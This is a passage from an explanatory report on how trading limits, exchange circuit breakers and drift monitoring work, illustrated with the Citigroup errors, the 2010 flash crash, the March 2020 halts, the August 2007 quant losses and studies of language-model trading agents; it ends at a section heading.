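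ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk. Its examples include new markets, new data feeds and changes to the controls themselves. An earlier incident at Citigroup involved a change to its controls. In January 2021 the firm switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router generated more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange raised the problem, because Citigroup's own monitoring relied on alerts from the disabled control.

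ESMA's list of changes also includes retraining a machine-learning component, so a firm that retrains its model every night has to decide how much testing each new version needs.

ESMA (2026) included a short section on artificial intelligence in the briefing because of its extended use in algorithmic trading. RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. ESMA therefore works with the existing rules, asking regulators to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments and holding firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also says that firms should set limits with the full range of signals an algorithm might receive in mind, including those from deep learning or generative AI.

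This guidance sets out what firms should consider but gives little help in choosing a number. A hard cap works the same way whether the order came from a person, a simple rule or a neural network. Soft limits are harder to apply to AI-generated signals because, as ESMA notes, conventional algorithms often act on those signals without human intervention. When they do, no trader reads the warning before the order goes out.

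### Soft limits and legitimate unusual orders

Soft limits exist because some very unusual orders are correct. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move its shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The position was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume, and each order exceeded the exchange's hard limit of €20 million, so the exchange rejected both. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction. The sale never went in, so the unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

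A hard limit had stopped a legitimate trade, and the hurried repair made it harmful. The 95% volume limit that Citigroup introduced in London in 2022 would also block an order of that size. The firm could still release it under the exception in RTS 6, but the approvals take time, and a closing auction runs on a fixed schedule.

The argument for hard limits is that the person who made a mistake is badly placed to catch it. Citigroup's trader believed the basket was worth $58 million, had seen a number that seemed to confirm it, and was used to pop-ups. A hard limit is an easy choice for baskets of hundreds of billions of dollars. It would cause almost no false alarms, because no legitimate order comes close to that size.

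Smaller mistakes are harder to block automatically. Citigroup's new hard limit of $4 billion per basket is about 69 times the size of the intended basket. If a trader typed $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would pass the hard limit and trigger only a soft one. A hard limit low enough to catch that mistake would also block legitimate baskets of the same size, so for such orders the firm depends on a person reading a warning.

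The FCA argued that well-designed pop-ups make traders pause and review an order. A short warning that puts the basket's total first would be better than 711 lines, but the final confirmation on 2 May was already close to that design. It displayed one total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". ESMA's suggestion that traders re-enter an order's details before overriding a warning seems more promising. A trader who had to type the basket's value in dollars would have typed 58 million, and PTE could have compared that with $196 billion.

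## Exchange-wide trading pauses and what they do to prices

The limits at Knight and Citigroup applied only to each firm's own orders. Prices can also collapse when every firm stays within its limits, because the firms' programs react to one another. An exchange can interrupt these reactions because all trading in its market passes through its computers. It stops matching buyers with sellers for a fixed time, whatever the traders' own systems are doing. During the pause, people can check whether news or a malfunction moved the price, and new buyers can enter orders, but anyone who urgently needs to sell has to wait.

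### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, traced this "flash crash" almost second by second in their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints much of the report's summary.

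The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

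That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, who trade very quickly by computer and seldom hold large positions, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon resold some of them. Each resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. If traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, a program following a 9% rule sells 4,500 in the next. If they trade the same contracts twice in that minute, volume doubles and the program sells 9,000, even though no new investors have arrived to buy them. On 6 May the program finished selling in 20 minutes. The same fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time.

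In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 a CME function called Stop Logic paused the E-mini for five seconds. The CFTC explained in testimony that month that Stop Logic triggers when orders could set off a cascade that would move the price beyond a set amount, and that the pause gives new orders time to arrive. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME before a Senate committee, said that the E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

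The fund group's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its stopping cannot have caused the recovery. Other investors also added to the selling pressure. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while net sales by all investors of its kind were 80,000 or more. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. In their account, longer-term buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices up.

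CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause and urged regulators to require something similar in every market. Its best evidence was that the E-mini and the equivalent shares had moved almost in step until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling and the shares, which had no such function, kept falling. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as that day's events allow. However, CME Group had an interest in the success of its own safeguard, and many traders bought futures while selling shares, so an event in one market affected the other. Buyers might also have appeared at 1056 without a pause.

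Later events in individual stocks complicate the case for automatic pauses. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause after extreme price moves, so that staff could check for bad data and assess the firm's risk. This was sensible for each firm, but many of them were market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Sell orders kept arriving and met "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote. The firms' separate pauses had removed buyers but left sellers in the market, unlike CME's pause, which held back both.

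Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most stocks had returned to reasonable prices by about 3:00 without a five-second pause of their own, but they recovered later than the market that had paused, and after many small investors had sold at absurd prices.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators judged that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. A short pause can let buyers catch up with a fast market, but it helps them much less if they have to work out what an economic shock means.

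### A moving price band for each stock

After the crash, the SEC banned stub quotes and approved trading pauses for single stocks, which the exchanges later replaced with a mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The working group consisted of the US stock exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

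Limit Up-Limit Down sets a band around each stock's recent price and blocks trades outside it. After the market opens, that price is the average of the trades in the previous five minutes, according to the NYSE. For stocks above $3, the band extends 5% either way for the largest companies and the most active exchange-traded funds (Tier 1) and 10% for the rest, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. It extends 20% for stocks between $0.75 and $3, and 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less, for stocks below $0.75.

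Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00. Its price band extends 5%, or $1.25, on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25, as in the LULD Plan website's own example. Heavy selling uses up the higher bids until the lowest offer is $23.75, and the stock enters a "limit state". If 2,000 shares are on offer at that price, all of them must be bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds for normal trading to continue. If even 100 remain, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies on every exchange, and it can extend the pause by another five minutes. An auction then restarts trading.

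The 15 seconds separate a momentary gap in orders from a lasting shortage of buyers. The band would also have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, because a bid below it cannot lead to a trade.

But the band moves with the price. If trades over the next few minutes average $24.00, the lower edge drops to $22.80. A stock can lose far more than 5% in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough, so the rule restricts the speed of a fall more than its size.

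On 24 August 2015, trading pauses in some securities removed information that traders needed to price others. US shares opened sharply lower, and Limit Up-Limit Down, which treats each security separately, paused trading in many of them, including exchange-traded funds. Such a fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds. When trading in those shares stops, market makers have trouble working out what the fund is worth and cannot easily protect themselves against a loss on it. They quote cautious prices or none at all, and the fund can then hit its own price band although nothing is wrong with the fund.

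Trading did not halt across the whole market that day. According to the Working Group's figures, the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6% in a day between the start of Limit Up-Limit Down and March 2020. After August 2015, the index's provider began using prices from all exchanges to calculate the index, which the Working Group thinks probably made it more accurate in 2020.

The way trading restarts also seems to affect whether it pauses again. In March 2020, some exchanges set a price range for the reopening auctions of exchange-traded funds and extended an auction if the price would otherwise have fallen outside the range. Nasdaq did not do this until later. Funds without this protection were more likely to enter another pause within five minutes and within 30 minutes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the exchanges listed different funds.

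### Halting the whole market

US exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The thresholds for stopping trading were falls of 250 and 400 points, which then corresponded to 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. Even so, on 27 October that year a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading for half an hour. When the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day.

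SEC staff concluded that the thresholds had been far too low, since the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. Nobody had made a mistake in operating the breaker, but the market had outgrown thresholds that were once reasonable. Citigroup's price threshold of March 2020 likewise stayed in place after the conditions that justified it had passed.

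In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, setting the trigger levels for a pause at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. The flash crash did not trigger a pause because the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the first level. The crash also came after 2:30 p.m., when the first level no longer applied. Since 2012 the exchanges have used falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, and the first two levels apply until 3:25 p.m.

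| | Limit Up-Limit Down | Market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| What it watches | One stock or fund | The S&P 500 index |
| Compared with | Average trade price over the previous five minutes | The previous day's close |
| Threshold | Usually 5%, 10% or 20%, up or down | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Response | 15-second limit state, then a five-minute pause | 15 minutes at 7% and at 13%, rest of the day at 20% |

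The 7% and 13% levels can each trigger only once a day. A central data service reads the index every second from 9:30 a.m. and sends a message when the index crosses a level, and the exchanges halt every stock. The whole market therefore depends on one index. The Working Group called the index a single point of failure because its provider, which calculated it at three sites, had no fully independent backup. The provider said it intended to have a separate organisation run such a backup.

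### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide rule first took effect during the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index fell by 7% on four days within two weeks. The MWCB Working Group gives these times and prices:

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
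| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds each time. CME did not receive the automatic message, so it stopped its index futures by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts in that time.

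The Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. After the reopening auctions, second-to-second swings in quoted prices quickly fell to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. On the three days with early halts, the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as that of ordinary opening auctions in January, which suggests that the halts had not driven traders away.

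The first two findings are convincing as a test of how the breaker operated, but they are weaker evidence that the halts calmed anyone. The exchanges' own experts acknowledged that early trading is often the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have steadied by mid-morning anyway. For 16 March, the comparison with conditions before the halt rests on a single second of trading. The organisations that ran the breaker also wrote the assessment, although they published detailed data with it.

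The three halts near the opening raised another difficulty. News had arrived overnight, and CME's futures had already fallen to their overnight limit of 5%, below which nobody could trade. Traders could not tell from the futures whether shares were about to fall by 5% or by 10%, which would have helped them prepare for a stock-market halt. In October 2020 CME widened its overnight limit to 7%. It also began reopening index futures five minutes before the end of a stock-market halt, so that futures prices could guide the auctions.

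Some experts at first doubted whether a halt so soon after the opening made sense. They considered starting the rule at 9:45 or using a higher threshold for the first minutes, but decided against both because bad news could break at 9:29 and traders had by then learned how the existing rule worked. Experience seems to have helped, since stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, though that halt also followed a more gradual fall and several hours of normal trading.

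### The magnet effect

A known threshold can change what traders do before prices reach it. A fund that must raise cash today while the index is down 6.5% has a reason to sell at once, because a halt may stop it from trading for 15 minutes and prices may be lower afterwards. If many funds reason this way, their selling triggers the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker, so any difference comes from the breaker. The breaker generally lowered share prices, according to MIT Sloan. Investors in the model know they cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, so those who have taken on a lot of risk want to reduce it beforehand. The price near the threshold therefore depends more on investors who are pessimistic about the stock.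 Prices also become more volatile there, which makes them more likely to cross the threshold. In a real market, the size of the effect depends on how many investors have taken on a lot of risk and how long they expect a halt to last.

China seemed to provide a real case in January 2016, when it introduced a market-wide breaker and withdrew it within days. Later that year, a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee cited some evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market neared a 7% fall, because traders wanted to get out before it closed. The subcommittee proposed raising the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%. But a 7% fall in the United States leads to a 15-minute pause, which gives traders much less reason to sell early than the threat of being locked in for the rest of the day. The US halts of October 1997 also fit this pattern. People who reviewed them thought that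 traders might have sold more after the first halt because the second threshold, which would end trading for the day, was so close.

Studies of the March 2020 halts disagree about the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold, as the effect predicts. But any study limited to days when the market fell 7% will find steep falls, whatever their cause. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry group, used detailed records of trades and quotes and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against a rush to sell. Both findings could be true, because prices can fall quickly on modest selling if buyers hold back.

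The Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% levels, partly because the index fell further after each halt. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a threshold is reached, and the 7% threshold cannot trigger a second halt on the same day. The index also fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These observations are more useful, but they are only two cases. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which has never triggered and which closes the market as China's rule did.

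There is far more data on single stocks. Chinese exchanges stop an ordinary stock from trading more than 10% above or below its previous close. In *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined the trades that led up to these limits on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2000 to 2011. They found that as a price approached its limit, each successive trade became less likely to push it closer, the opposite of what would happen if the limits acted as magnets. This "cooling-off" effect was stronger before lower limits than before upper ones. The average trade also shrank as the price approached the limit.

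This result does not transfer easily to market-wide halts. A trader whose stock reaches a daily limit can still sell at that price if a buyer appears, and can sell other stocks meanwhile. Neither is possible in a market-wide halt. Wan and colleagues also ran their statistical test only on days when a stock reached its limit, so they did not compare those days with days when it came close without reaching it.

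### The day without a pause

Nobody can observe how prices would have moved on 16 March 2020 without the trading halt. Researchers can compare the minutes before and after a pause, but pauses follow extreme moves, which often fade on their own. Comparing days with and without halts is also flawed, because the halts occurred on the worst days. Even on days without a halt, traders know that one could occur, so researchers cannot use those days to learn how traders would behave without the rule.

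Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can rerun the same market under different rules. In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) simulated 1,000 simple traders trading one stock with a fair price of 10,000. For part of each run, 15% of orders were replaced with mistaken orders to sell at whatever price buyers were offering. When the rules were too loose to have any effect, the price fell by about 2,050 on average. Under one moderately tight setting, it fell by 315, whether the exchange used a price limit or a circuit breaker.

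The circuit breaker did better than the price limit when the limit moved quickly with the price. In one such setting, the average fall was 1,222 with the breaker and 2,000 with the price limit. Under the price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up at the lower edge. As the edge moved down, it left behind layers of these orders, which blocked any recovery.

The benefit comes partly from how Mizuta and Yagi set up the simulation. In it, mistaken orders stop after a set time, and time spent in a halt counts toward that limit, so a pause automatically prevents some of them. This fairly represents a faulty program like Knight's if staff fix it during the pause, but it does not represent bad news, which is still there when trading resumes. The simulated traders also do not know that a halt is coming, so they cannot rush to sell ahead of it. Mizuta and Yagi limit their preference for circuit breakers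 to single stocks and erroneous orders. Other researchers have tested pauses on simulated traders that use language models.

### Price bands for overnight trading

The exchanges that operate Limit Up-Limit Down reviewed a year of data in the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* and found no reason to recalibrate the price bands for ordinary trading hours. They are now focusing on overnight trading.

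On 10 April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade shares 23 hours a day, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*. Nasdaq cannot start until the central data services are ready to run overnight. Their operators filed a proposal with the SEC to run them from 9 p.m. Sunday to 8 p.m. Friday, with an hour's break on the evenings in between. Fewer people trade at night, so a moderately large order can move a price much further than it would at noon.

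The exchanges therefore proposed price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the SEC approved them in 2026 after receiving no comments. According to the LULD Plan proposal, the exchanges do not yet have the data to set the bands properly, so they will begin with temporary bands and collect records of overnight trading to design permanent protections. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start of the longer hours.

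These bands protect single securities. The market-wide breaker monitors the index only from 9:30 a.m. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, calls for coordinated rules outside regular hours as well. Three of the four halts in March 2020 followed overnight news that had already driven futures to their limit. Under the present rule, similar news at 2 a.m. could set off a broad fall in share prices more than seven hours before the market-wide breaker can act.

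## August 2007 and alarms for trading models that no longer fit

Circuit breakers react to public prices. A quantitative fund, which chooses trades by statistical model, also has to judge whether its model still works, and its main evidence is its own profit and loss. Losses may mean that the model no longer fits the market, or they may only be temporary. In the second week of August 2007, managers of some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had about three days to decide which was the case. Many cut their positions shortly before prices recovered.

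### A simulated fund

Hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that resembles what many of the funds did. Each day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, expecting part of the move to reverse. With *N* stocks, the weight of stock *i* on day *t* is

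w(i, t) = −(1/N) × [R(i, t−1) − R(m, t−1)]

where R(i, t−1) is the stock's return on the previous day and R(m, t−1) is the average return of all the stocks. If three stocks returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, the strategy shorts the one that rose, buys the one that fell in an equal amount, and leaves the other alone. Because purchases and short sales are equal, a rise or fall in the whole market should roughly cancel out.

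Many funds also borrowed to enlarge their positions. At 8:1 leverage, $25 million of capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales, which multiplies the strategy's basic returns by four.

| Date in 2007 | Basic return | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
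| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

In 2006 the strategy had earned an average of 0.15% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. By that record, and assuming daily returns are independent, the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, but the result for the whole week was unremarkable.

Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds with similar portfolios sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Those funds would have sold stocks that had fallen and bought back stocks that had risen. The stocks that had fallen therefore kept falling, and every fund betting on a reversal lost money. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, voluntarily or because their lenders required it, and pushed prices further in the same direction. By Friday the selling had eased and prices swung back.

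Khandani and Lo stress that this account rests on indirect evidence. They had no access to the funds' trading records, their strategy ignores trading costs, and they cannot say whether the first sales were forced or voluntary. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and moved the start earlier. They identified a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. The daily simulation shows a profit for that Monday, so a fund that looked only at daily results for a similar strategy could have missed the start.

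### Three causes of the same loss

A change in the inputs, the first part of drift, does not necessarily break a model. Suppose stocks used to move by 1% a day and now move by 3%. The reversal strategy now receives inputs that were rare before, but the moves may still reverse as they used to. Larger swings in profit could then come from larger bets, and the fund might only need to trade smaller amounts.

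A fund has a deeper problem if the relation between inputs and returns changes, because price moves that used to reverse no longer do. The simulated strategy had been weakening in this way for years. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007, which Khandani and Lo attribute to growing competition and changes in the market, among other causes. To match its average return of 1998, the strategy would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007, up from 2:1 in 1998. According to Khandani and Lo, managers typically responded to such declines by borrowing more to take larger positions, which made the sudden losses of August much more dangerous.

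Crowding can cause losses even if nothing is wrong with the model's forecasts. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys stocks with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even numbers. If one large fund sells this portfolio quickly, every other fund holding it loses money, even though the numbers are unrelated to the companies' performance. The relation between inputs and returns does change for a few days, but the traders' own positions cause the change, and it can reverse once they finish selling.

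Some evidence available that week pointed to crowding. Major market indexes were unremarkable on 7 and 8 August. In the simulation, the smallest tenth of companies gained on each of the three bad days, while several groups of mid-sized companies lost 8–9% in total. Large funds find tiny stocks hard to trade and see little profit in the biggest ones, so heavy losses among mid-sized companies suggest that similar funds were selling. Khandani and Lo note that one analyst, Rothman, blamed the losses on forced selling in a study first released on 9 August, the day before the rebound. But a fund that diagnosed the cause correctly still would not have known when the selling would end. Khandani and Lo found signs that funds continued to unwind such portfolios until the end of 2007.

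Testing the strategy on past crises could have made it look safer than it was. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused severe losses at Long-Term Capital Management and other bond-trading funds, the simulated strategy showed little or no effect. By August 2007, more money had flowed into similar strategies, and funds had probably borrowed more.

### Comparing today's inputs with the training data

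The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a model's inputs have shifted. An analyst divides an input into ranges and compares the share of cases in each range during training, e, with the share now, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The figures below are invented. They describe how far stocks moved from the market average on the previous day.

| Previous day's return relative to the market | Share in training, e | Share now, a | Contribution to PSI |
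|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.04 |
| −1% to +1% | 60% | 40% | −0.20 × ln(0.67) = 0.08 |
| Above +1% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.16 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.16 would justify a closer look. The result depends partly on how the analyst draws the ranges.

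A firm can calculate the PSI the same day because it doesn't depend on the trades' results. But like other alarms that check only inputs, including those for unfamiliar camera images in cars, it misses a change that affects only the relation between inputs and returns.

### Adding up shortfalls in returns

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test monitors results instead. It adds up small shortfalls until the total is too large to put down to chance. The statistics software JMP offers a version for detecting a fall, which for daily returns looks like this:

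S(t) = max{0, S(t−1) + [μ − x(t)]/σ − k}

Here x(t) is the day's return, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from a period when the model worked. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary shortfalls from building up. The alarm sounds when S(t) exceeds a threshold h.

A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that an allowance of half the shift to be detected gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The test then takes an average of 10.4 observations to detect such a shift. If nothing has changed, a test for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. With daily returns, that is a delay of about two weeks and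 a false alarm roughly every 22 months. Testing only for falls halves the false alarms, to about one in 930 trading days.

For the simulated strategy, the calculation uses the mean and standard deviation from 2006. On Monday 6 August the sum is zero. On Tuesday the return is 2.52 standard deviations below the mean, so the sum rises to 2.52 − 0.5 = 2.02. On Wednesday the return is 5.73 standard deviations below the mean, and the sum reaches 2.02 + 5.73 − 0.5 = 7.25, which sets off the alarm. The sum rises to 12.5 on Thursday and falls to 0.9 on Friday.

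In a sudden crash like this one, the CUSUM test is no faster than a simple check for any single day more than three standard deviations below the mean, which would also have caught Wednesday's loss. It detects persistent moderate declines much faster. According to JMP, the average delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation is 38 observations with CUSUM, compared with 155 for a chart that judges each observation separately.

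The alarm also depends heavily on the baseline. The simulated strategy's standard deviation was 1.68% in 2000, more than three times its level in 2006. With the 2000 figure, the sum would have peaked at about 2.8 on Thursday, and there would have been no alarm all week. The published delays and false-alarm rates assume that the mean and standard deviation are known and that random variation is well behaved. Market returns have more extreme days than this assumes, so a real fund would probably have more false alarms.

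### Why returns are slow evidence

A shift of one standard deviation is far larger than most changes a fund needs to detect. If the simulated strategy stopped making money, its average daily return would fall from 0.15% to zero, a shift of only 0.29 standard deviations. According to JMP's figures, the average delay is 139 observations for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations and 38 for a shift of 0.5. A fund using the standard setting would therefore take several months, on average, to detect that its strategy had stopped making money.

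Tuning the test for smaller shifts would help, but noise in the daily returns would still slow detection. After *n* days, the average return is uncertain by about 0.52%/√n, so the gap between 0.15% and zero reaches twice that uncertainty only after 48 trading days. This estimate is optimistic, because the simulated strategy pays no trading costs and earns unusually steady profits. For a strategy whose annual return equals the standard deviation of its annual returns, which many funds would consider respectable, the same calculation gives about 1,000 trading days, or four years.

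Results can also arrive late. A fund can score a forecast of tomorrow's return tomorrow, but it must wait a month to score a forecast of the next month's return, which gives it only 12 non-overlapping results a year. Until each result arrives, the fund can track interim profits, but these are an even noisier test of the forecast.

### What a fund can do after an alarm

A fund can respond to an alarm by alerting a person, who decides what to do. It can also reduce its positions, stop sending new orders, sell everything or switch to a simpler model. Some of these decisions can be made in advance with a drawdown limit, which sets how far a portfolio can fall from its highest value so far before the fund must cut or close its positions. Knight Capital's automatic stops on losses in one trading group worked in a similar way.

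The table shows the results of several responses to the simulated strategy's losses at 8:1 leverage, with daily returns added up from 6 to 10 August. The last column shows the results if the strategy had lost another 11.43% on Friday, as it had on Thursday.

| Response | Actual week | If Friday had repeated Thursday's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert and keep all positions | −1.7% | −36.8% |
| Halve positions after Wednesday's close | −7.8% | −25.4% |
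| Close positions after Wednesday's close | −14.0% | −14.0% |
| Close positions after Thursday's close | −25.4% | −25.4% |

A 10% drawdown limit, checked at each close, would have closed the positions on Wednesday. A 20% limit would have closed them on Thursday, after nearly all the losses and just before a gain of 23.67%. The looser limit would therefore have done worse than the tighter one, and both would have done worse than no limit. But if these two Fridays had been the only possibilities, holding the positions on Wednesday night would have beaten closing them on average only if the chance of a rebound was above about 65%, and few managers could have been that confident.

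The table also assumes that a fund can sell at closing prices without moving them. That was not true in August 2007, when many funds were selling the same stocks. Khandani and Lo describe cutting risk after Wednesday's losses as both prudent and disastrous, because each fund that did so added to the others' losses. Not every fund could keep its positions, however, since a lender could withdraw credit when a portfolio fell past an agreed level.

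A fund that halts new orders avoids adding to the selling but keeps its existing positions. Halting suits the reversal strategy poorly, because that strategy replaces its positions daily and would have needed new trades to earn Friday's full gain. Researchers have since compared halting with selling in a simulated market of language-model traders. A simpler model is a sensible fallback if a complicated one has learned a relation that no longer holds. It protects less against crowding, because simple strategies are often popular. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated is about as simple as a trading model can be, yet it lost a quarter of its capital in three days at 8:1 leverage.

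### Bank guidance and learned trading models

US bank regulators let each bank choose how to test its models and how to respond to the results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance in place since 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and set their own thresholds for acceptable performance. If results stay outside those thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance doesn't prescribe a drift test such as the PSI or CUSUM.

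The agencies say that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, but they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that takes actions) because they are new and changing quickly. It covers a neural network that only predicts returns but not a language-model agent that places trades, so the bank has to decide for itself what controls such an agent needs. The consultancy KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including agentic ones.

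The guidance recommends assessing models together as well as individually, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. This could reveal crowding within a bank, but it would not have shown a fund in 2007 how many competitors held the same stocks, which was the most important information.

The baseline is harder to define for models that keep learning. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, warn that adaptive learning complicates traditional validation and risk assessment. A CUSUM test compares returns with the record of a particular model, but a firm that retrains its model every night never collects 48 days of results for any one version. The firm can test the whole retraining process instead, but then good results from earlier versions may hide a bad new version.

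Trained trading agents may also repeat the selling of August 2007. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common training method that divides an agent's rewards by market volatility, so that the agent holds smaller positions when volatility rises. This is reasonable for one agent, but if many agents learn the same behavior, a burst of volatility could lead them all to sell at once.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines agents built on the same AI model. This preliminary mathematical study, by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, concludes that adding more agents does not spread the risk they share and that monitoring cannot remove it, so firms would have to limit their dependence on any single model beforehand. The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion about monitoring assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action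 in time. That assumption fits a completed sale better than a fund's decision to keep selling for three days, which a person could still have stopped.

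## Language-model trading agents in a simulated crash

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read a headline and a list of recent prices and reply with an order to buy or sell. Developers have built trading agents around these models, and many of the agents share the same few models and news feeds, so they might all sell at once, as many quantitative funds did in August 2007. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how three models trade and simulated a market in which hundreds of agents trade the same way. The simulation let them switch safeguards on one at a time, which nobody can do in a real crash.

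### How three models traded one position

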